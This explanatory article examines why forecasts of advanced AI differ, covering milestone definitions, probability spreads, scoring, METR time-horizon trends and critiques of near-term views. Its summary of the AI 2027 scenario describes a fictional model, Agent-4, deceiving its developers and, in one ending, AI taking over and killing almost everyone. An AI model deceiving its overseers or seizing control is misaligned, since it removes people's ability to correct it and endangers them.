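# Why AI researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is, and how soon

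## What it means to put a probability on advanced AI

Advanced AI is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, ranging from the late 2020s into the twenty-second century. People who hold the near-term view think it will likely arrive within a few years. People who hold the gradual view think such forecasts are overconfident, because they expect progress in AI, or its effect on the world, to be slower and more uneven. The middle view, which is typical in surveys of experts, is that advanced AI will probably arrive this century but the date is very uncertain.

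Almost every forecast in the dispute combines a milestone, a date and a probability, as in "a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050". Readers can misunderstand any of the three.

### The milestones

Forecasters usually call the target artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as skilled humans across nearly all non-physical work. They do not agree on a more exact definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in use. They think mismatched definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement over dates, though a substantial part remains when the definitions are the same.

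Five milestones matter most here. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The third is AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), part of a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a detailed test for it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the other two, the automated coder and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), and defines both in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It adopted TED-AI from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt.

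| Milestone | Whom the AI must outdo | At what work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Unaided and cheaper; feasibility is enough |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Unaided and cheaper; feasibility is enough |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | The 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
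| TED-AI | Top human experts, whom it must at least equal | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None on price or sale |
| Automated coder | An AI company's own software engineers | Software engineering | The company would rather lay the engineers off than stop using AI for this work |

HLMI and FAOL include physical work, so a lack of good robots would delay both of them but not LEAP's AGI. TED-AI could exist inside one company's data centre, whereas LEAP's AGI has to be on the market. The automated coder is by far the narrowest of the five. It requires that a company would rather lose its engineers, including whatever they do to direct and check the work, than lose the AI. This is easy to confuse with AI writing most of a company's code, which has already happened. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged (*Handoff at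 Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

Sources define the same labels differently. An older survey used "HLMI" for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than doing every task, and Sarma and colleagues list that older definition. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

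Two researchers can agree about how the technology will develop and still give different dates for "human-level AI", because they define the term differently. Suppose both expect AI that can replace a company's programmers in 2029, AI that beats most professionals at desk work in 2036, and machines that can wire a house more cheaply than an electrician in 2065. If one takes "human-level AI" to mean an automated coder and the other takes it to mean full automation of labor (FAOL), the first will answer 2029 and the second 2065.

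The gap can widen again if the question concerns effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. Computer scientists typically forecast the first and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that one reason for a lag is that some experience takes calendar time to acquire. A system of enormous raw intelligence might therefore still need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to become competent at a senior level.

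Wording alone may have an even larger effect. The researchers in the 2023 survey put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but on full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ.

### Dates as a spread

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. Strictly, it spreads probability over many dates and leaves some for "never". The chance of arrival by a given year is the total probability up to that year, so it can't fall as the year moves later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2021 Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of transformative AI at a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about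 two thirds by 2100. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

One person can consistently give advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Together, these estimates imply a 70% chance that it arrives between those dates and a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. A journalist who quotes only one of the estimates can make the speaker sound like a sceptic or an enthusiast, depending on which one they choose.

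The median of a forecaster's spread is the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The mode is the single most likely year. An 80% range runs from the date by which they give it a 10% chance to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. The mode, the median and the late end of the range can be far apart, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but might arrive very late, which gives the spread a long right-hand tail. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and a prominent proponent of the near-term view. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

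Newspapers have mixed these numbers up. Around the turn of 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast from 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that they were comparing an old mode with new medians or model outputs. His median for AGI had moved from 2028, not 2027, to the end of 2030.

A forecaster's median date also moves later as time passes without the milestone, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving 28% to the present US presidential term, 35% to the next and the remainder to later ones. Suppose the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2029. The 28% is gone, and the remaining 72% scales up to 100%. Half of 72 is 36, one point more than the next term's 35, so the new median falls just after that term ends, in early 2033. A later date is therefore not in itself an admission of error, but a forecaster whose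 date keeps moving by more than this calculation allows should explain why.

Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. The headline result of LEAP's 2026 survey was a median date of 2050 for AGI, but that date assumes AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% (half of 80%), and the overall median falls in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two different questions. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts assume progress at the fastest technically feasible pace. Someone who accepts its whole model but expects governments to slow development should forecast later dates.

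Each researcher in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment. The resulting median is the median of the average curve and may not match any respondent's view. The average curve can also be wide because respondents disagree, even if each of them is fairly sure.

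### Scoring a probability

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen.

Forecasters mostly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

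Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A person who believes 60% and says 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In practice, small differences in the average score matter a lot. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, treat a gap of 0.017 as equivalent to about a year of progress in language models.

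A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If three of ten events happen, someone who gave all ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the other seven scores 0.01, even though their forecasts were too cautious to be perfectly calibrated.

People can score a forecast only if they agree on whether the event happened, and agreeing on this is hard for AGI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares reaching AGI to hiking into a cloud, which hikers can see clearly from a distance even though they can't name the step at which they entered it. In early 2026, Ord thought it was already debatable whether existing systems counted as AGI. LEAP avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half its panel will agree that AGI exists.

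That device can mislead too, because the share of people who would choose a scenario is not the scenario's probability. An earlier LEAP question was about the share of panellists who would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best match to reality. Someone 60% sure of a scenario whose arrival would be obvious to everyone should see a 60% chance that nearly the whole panel chooses it and a 40% chance that almost nobody does. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers objected, and the exchange is in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

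### Two meanings of "overconfident"

Critics who call a forecast overconfident may mean that its probability is too high, such as 90% by 2030 when the evidence supports 20%. Or they may mean that its range of dates is too narrow given the evidence. People often confuse these complaints, but addressing them can require opposite changes, since widening the range can raise the probability of an early date.

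Being less certain about when advanced AI will arrive can mean giving a higher probability to it arriving soon. A forecaster with a median of 2050 and an 80% range of 2045 to 2055 gives almost no chance of arrival by 2030. If the forecaster decides that nobody could know the date so precisely and widens the range to 2030–2090, that chance rises to 10%. For the same reason, giving a 1% chance of arrival by 2030 can be as overconfident as giving a 90% chance.

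Ord gives two reasons for wide ranges. Informed people disagree so much that a forecaster who gives a narrow range is assuming that hardly any peers have better judgment, and many of those peers give wide ranges themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years away to a hundred, which still leaves about a 1 in 5 chance within five years. A forecaster who really does know more than the others will lose accuracy by giving a wide range that ignores that knowledge. Even so, the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who names a narrow window, early or late.

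A single revision can address both complaints. In August 2026, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought the project's model was overconfident. It gave a 70% probability that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster cut these figures to 60% and 80%, which lowered the near-term probability and left more probability on dates after January 2035.

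### What one event can settle

Advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all, and a single event is a very poor test of calibration. If someone gives 90% to arrival by 2030 and nothing arrives, they may still be well calibrated, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. Even ten outcomes are a weak test. A forecaster who says 70% on ten unrelated questions, when the true chance of each is 50%, will see seven or more come true about one time in six.

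The same event can still shift a reader's belief between two forecasters. The reader should multiply their earlier odds on the two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities each gave to what happened. Suppose Ana gave a 90% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2030, Ben gave 10%, and it does not arrive. Ana gave that outcome 10% and Ben gave it 90%, so the odds in Ben's favour are multiplied by nine. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Ben by nine to one, and a reader who had favoured Ana by three to one should now favour Ben by three to one. If the milestone had arrived by 2030, the odds would have shifted towards Ana by the same factor.

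Real disagreements are usually milder than this, so the outcome is weaker evidence about who is right. Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance of reaching a milestone by 2028, for example, and a rival might give 10%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the rival will have given that outcome 90% and Kokotajlo 73%, which shifts the odds toward the rival by a factor of only about 1.2. If it has arrived, the odds shift toward Kokotajlo by a factor of 2.7. People who declare near-term forecasters refuted when a named year passes will therefore usually be overstating the evidence.

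A long-range forecast can only be judged by the forecaster's accuracy on shorter-range questions, by the reasoning behind the forecast, or by waiting. Shorter-range forecasts can be scored sooner. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for example, covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But Sarma and colleagues point out that people who forecast well on short-range, well-specified questions may not do so on long-range, vague ones.

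The short questions can also miss what forecasters disagree about. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about what the scores mean. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle who is right about AGI. To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) for *Conditional Trees*. They drew up 75 questions whose answers ought to change a participant's mind about the long-run risk from AI.

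Readers can judge the reasoning behind a forecast without any resolved questions, but they then have to weigh the arguments that divide the experts. Waiting would reveal the outcome, but Ord doubts that the uncertainty will clear before the events are upon us, when it would be too late for all but the most hurried responses.

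## The case that advanced AI is likely within a few years

The heads of three leading AI companies expect advanced AI soon. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if the exponential trend continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats people at essentially everything. In June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called AGI "only a few years out". Benjamin Todd quotes both in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, updated October 2026), written for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. According to Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI went further, telling the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July that we are now "in the singularity", a term for runaway progress driven by AI.

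All three sell AI, so their forecasts are weak evidence by themselves. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to similar forecasts from researchers inside the companies. If nobody there expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one was coming, so it must count for something that some of them do expect it. But the main argument for the near-term view doesn't need anyone's authority. It has four steps:

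1. The methods behind recent progress will keep working for at least a few more years.
2. AI's abilities will therefore keep rising along their recent trends.
3. On those trends, AI will take over programming at the AI companies and then most of their research.
4. Progress will then speed up, because AI will be doing the work that produces better AI.

So far the methods have kept working and the trends have held. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and there is some evidence that it has begun to speed up research there. Nobody has yet automated AI research as a whole, and the argument's claims about 2027 and later are all inferences.

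Some people accept only part of this argument. Todd thinks existing trends point to a general "digital worker", able to do most jobs that people do on a computer, by the early 2030s, and that faster research could bring it sooner. Many people who work on AI safety expect much more. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks their view into three predictions: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams is sceptical of these predictions.

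### The four drivers

Todd attributes recent progress to four methods. The oldest is pretraining, in which a neural network predicts missing text across trillions of pieces of data and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. With more computation, developers can train larger networks on more data. By Todd's figures, the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends have increased "effective" computation about twelvefold a year.

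Growing twelvefold a year for five years multiplies effective computation by about 250,000. That is close to the 300,000-fold increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In 2019, GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. By 2023, GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Todd expects another increase of that size to be possible by around 2028. Pretraining has grown somewhat more slowly recently, which Todd attributes to companies finding more effective uses for their chips.

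One of those uses is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Developers can also use the correct solutions to train the next model, which eases the shortage of good text. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1, which added reinforcement learning to a later version of GPT-4, scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 2% in late 2024. By September 2026, the best score was 94% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

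Models also do better when they reason for longer before answering, which takes more computation. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it let the model think for up to 100 times longer than normal. Todd estimates that the AI that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, did about a thousand years' worth of human thinking. A company with an important enough problem can therefore pay for abilities that would otherwise become affordable only a couple of years later.

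The fourth driver is agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model a memory and tools and feeds the result of each action back to it so it can revise its plan. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. This may explain why coding agents seemed to improve suddenly. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make agents work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, Karpathy wrote of having "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

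Todd argued in March 2025 that all four drivers would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. The next two years are fairly secure because companies are already building the data centres. Beyond that, Todd's argument depends on researchers finding new methods as the old ones run out. They have done so every year or two, but the record is short. There is also reason to expect a slowdown in reinforcement learning. It took up a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and now takes up most of it, so it can grow only as fast as the total.

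### How METR measures progress

The most cited trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

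METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people to attempt each task and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, and falls back on expert estimates where it lacks reliable times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

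P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the chance of success is 80%. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h. According to Todd, the best models in September 2026 had a 50% horizon of more than 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours.

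A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every task that takes people two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

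The 50% horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that an AI model completes half the time, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more than tripled each year. Growth has been faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. It reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

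METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or longer. By May it was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although for some tasks it has only a few human attempts or none that succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which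 would understate how long those tasks are and affect the growth rate.

### Extrapolating the trend

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Getting from 27 hours to a working month takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6, doublings, and getting to a working year takes log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives how long that would take. The table also shows the same calculation for 80% success, starting from Todd's figure of three hours in September 2026.

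| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success | A working month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 27 hours at 50% success | A working year | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 3 hours at 80% success | A working month | 5.8 | 21 months | 41 months |
| 3 hours at 80% success | A working year | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

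On these figures, AI would succeed at half of month-long tasks between late summer 2027 and mid-2028, and at half of year-long tasks between autumn 2028 and mid-2030. At the slow rate, it would succeed at 80% of year-long tasks in early 2032, which is the latest date in the table and only about five years away.

The biggest assumption is that the doubling time stays the same. Early in 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that by March Cotra thought this was too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours just two and a half months after an earlier model reached about five. METR's November figure, on different tasks, was 27 hours. The trend could speed up again if a model that can do month-long tasks already has most of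 the skills for year-long ones. It could also return to the slower rate now that the easy growth in reinforcement learning is used up.

An error in the starting point matters less. If METR's estimate is 2.3 times the true horizon, AI needs 1.2 more doublings, which adds about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

The kind of work matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons on other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on some kind of work is 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of two years at the fast rate and nearly four at the slow one. This assumes that horizons grow equally fast on that work, which they may not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming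 and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Even within programming, METR's two-hour tasks are those a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter.

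Judgment is even harder to extrapolate. In one test in METR's November report, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and Todd expects those abilities to follow the same upward trend from a lower starting point. If so, a model that could do year-long coding projects could probably do several days or weeks of messier office work, which Todd thinks would fall just short of AGI.

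### From programming to AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on programming because they expect it to lead to everything else. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. They chose earlier dates mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Both had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

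Going from three hours to a working year takes 9.4 doublings. At a steady four months each, those would take until late 2029, so Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 requires the doublings to get faster, which the AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for.

AI already seems to be making programmers at AI companies much faster. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern. The coding speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in surveys rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. Both reports come from companies and employees describing their own work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the current speed-up is about twofold and projects that it will reach 20-fold in 2028 if the trend continues.

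When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so the researcher gets less than twice as much done. To speed up research much more, AI also has to help with the rest of the job, such as deciding which experiments to run.

The most direct evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of this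 increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

If METR is right, AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

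Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The loop could weaken at any stage. Extra labour might achieve little if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that better AI supplies much more labour than he had believed. They also count against the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, because research has already sped up about twofold without hitting one. A bottleneck could still appear at a fourfold or tenfold speedup, which nobody has yet observed.

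### The scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents this chain of events as a detailed story. It predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more in the decade after its publication than the Industrial Revolution did. It also calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will arrive by the end of the 2020s.

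The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which builds enormous data centres and designs its models to be good at AI research above all. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 speeds up improvements to the company's algorithms by 50%. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy the next month.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March 2027, after two breakthroughs in training and memory. Agent-3 is better at coding than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but research becomes only about four times as fast, because coding isn't the only thing limiting it. By September, Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research itself, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

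OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings, and superintelligence arrives by mid-2028 in both. In one, they keep using Agent-4 to stay ahead of China, and AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, switch to a model whose reasoning they can read, and stay in control.

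The writers did not expect events to follow the story closely. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be, but that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. They set the dates close to Kokotajlo's median at the time they began writing, but his median had moved back to 2028 by the time they published. Events have since moved somewhat more slowly than in the story.

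Readers can also accept the forecast dates for coding but reject the predictions that follow. The time-horizon trend is evidence about when a company might build something like Agent-3. There is no comparable evidence for the jump from a fourfold speed-up in March to a 50-fold one in September, which depends on the feedback loop being as strong as the writers think.

### Why the next few years matter most

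Todd puts so much of the probability on the years around 2030 because of trends in computing and investment. AI has improved quickly because companies have increased their spending on chips and researchers, but they can't keep increasing it at the same rate for much longer.

Chips are probably the hardest limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already takes up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once AI has taken the rest, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Todd thinks chip production might then grow by only 20% a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, AI computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with the three- to fivefold annual growth of recent years. Progress that used to take two years might take three to five, or longer if AI companies also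 ran short of researchers.

Money could loosen some of these limits. The leading AI companies' combined revenue is running at about $100 billion a year, and it has more than tripled every year for over four years. If that continued, it would reach about $10 trillion in around 2030. Todd thinks AI that earned so much would have to be able to do most remote work. This argument for a date near 2030 doesn't rely on test scores, although revenue would stop growing this fast if AI's abilities stopped improving.

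If AI becomes good enough to pay for its own growth or to do much of the AI research before about 2028 to 2032, progress can continue or speed up. Otherwise it will probably slow, and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will fall. Todd estimates a roughly 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years and a 30% chance that it will do so later but before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades. These odds assume no major pause in AI development, and Todd says they can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

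## The case that such forecasts are overconfident

A near-term forecast can be wrong about what AI will ever be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or how quickly the world will change afterwards. Critics often don't distinguish between these claims, although an argument against one may not apply to the others. For instance, even if hospitals take 30 years to reorganise around AI, a company could still have AGI in its data centre by 2030.

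The best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, mainly doubt that the world will change quickly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think today's methods lack something that human-level intelligence requires. The philosopher Dan Williams accepts the direction AI is heading in, but doubts that it will move as fast or go as far as proponents of the near-term view predict.

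### From a new model to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that people can keep control of it, as they have of earlier tools, and that its effects will build up over decades. They call this the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. The word "normal" misleads many readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too.

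Their argument starts from a distinction between inventing a technology, making useful products from it, and getting people to use them. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next large language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan, in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, splits diffusion again, into early use by individuals and later changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits:

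| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
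| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Speeding up one stage does little to shorten the total time if another stage takes much longer. Suppose a technology needs two years for invention, two for products, six for early adoption and 20 for adaptation, or 30 years in all. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls only to 28.2 years. The last stage can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

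Faster work can also fail to produce anything of value. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of legal services, where competition is so strong that productivity gains can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, they may file twice as many.

Many people on the near-term side think a capable enough AI would skip most of these stages. They argue that a company that already employs remote workers knows how to brief them and check their work, so it could take on an AI in the same way, with no new product and little reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" and expect each company to need careful tests of what it can safely hand over. Nobody has been able to test either view properly, because no AI on sale yet matches a good remote worker across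 a whole job.

Limits on how quickly AI can change the world after it is invented affect only forecasts of its consequences. They give no reason to lower the chance that TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's milestone of AI that at least equals top experts, will exist by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same conclusion. They expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they told readers who had become more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 that the disappointment was no evidence for it. By the same reasoning, the mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't count against their view.

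The near-term argument also relies on a feedback loop inside a single AI company, where the limits on how fast AI spreads are weakest. A company that uses its own models to write software, as Anthropic does, has no customers to win over and few laws to wait for, so slow adoption in hospitals and courts would do little to stop the loop.

### Whether AGI would be a turning point

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that people could doubt whether AGI had arrived, and that its arrival would not immediately change world politics. In both respects it would differ from the first atomic bomb, which many people imagine it will resemble. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AGI were as momentous as the bomb, informed people wouldn't disagree about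 whether it had arrived.

They also think that what an AI can do depends partly on what people let it do. An AI might know enough to outperform a medical researcher, but it can't do the researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. Laboratory tests of the AI wouldn't reveal this limit, because it comes from the law. When AI does take over tasks, those tasks become cheaper and people move to work that AI can't yet do, so the standard of "better than humans at most valuable work" keeps changing.

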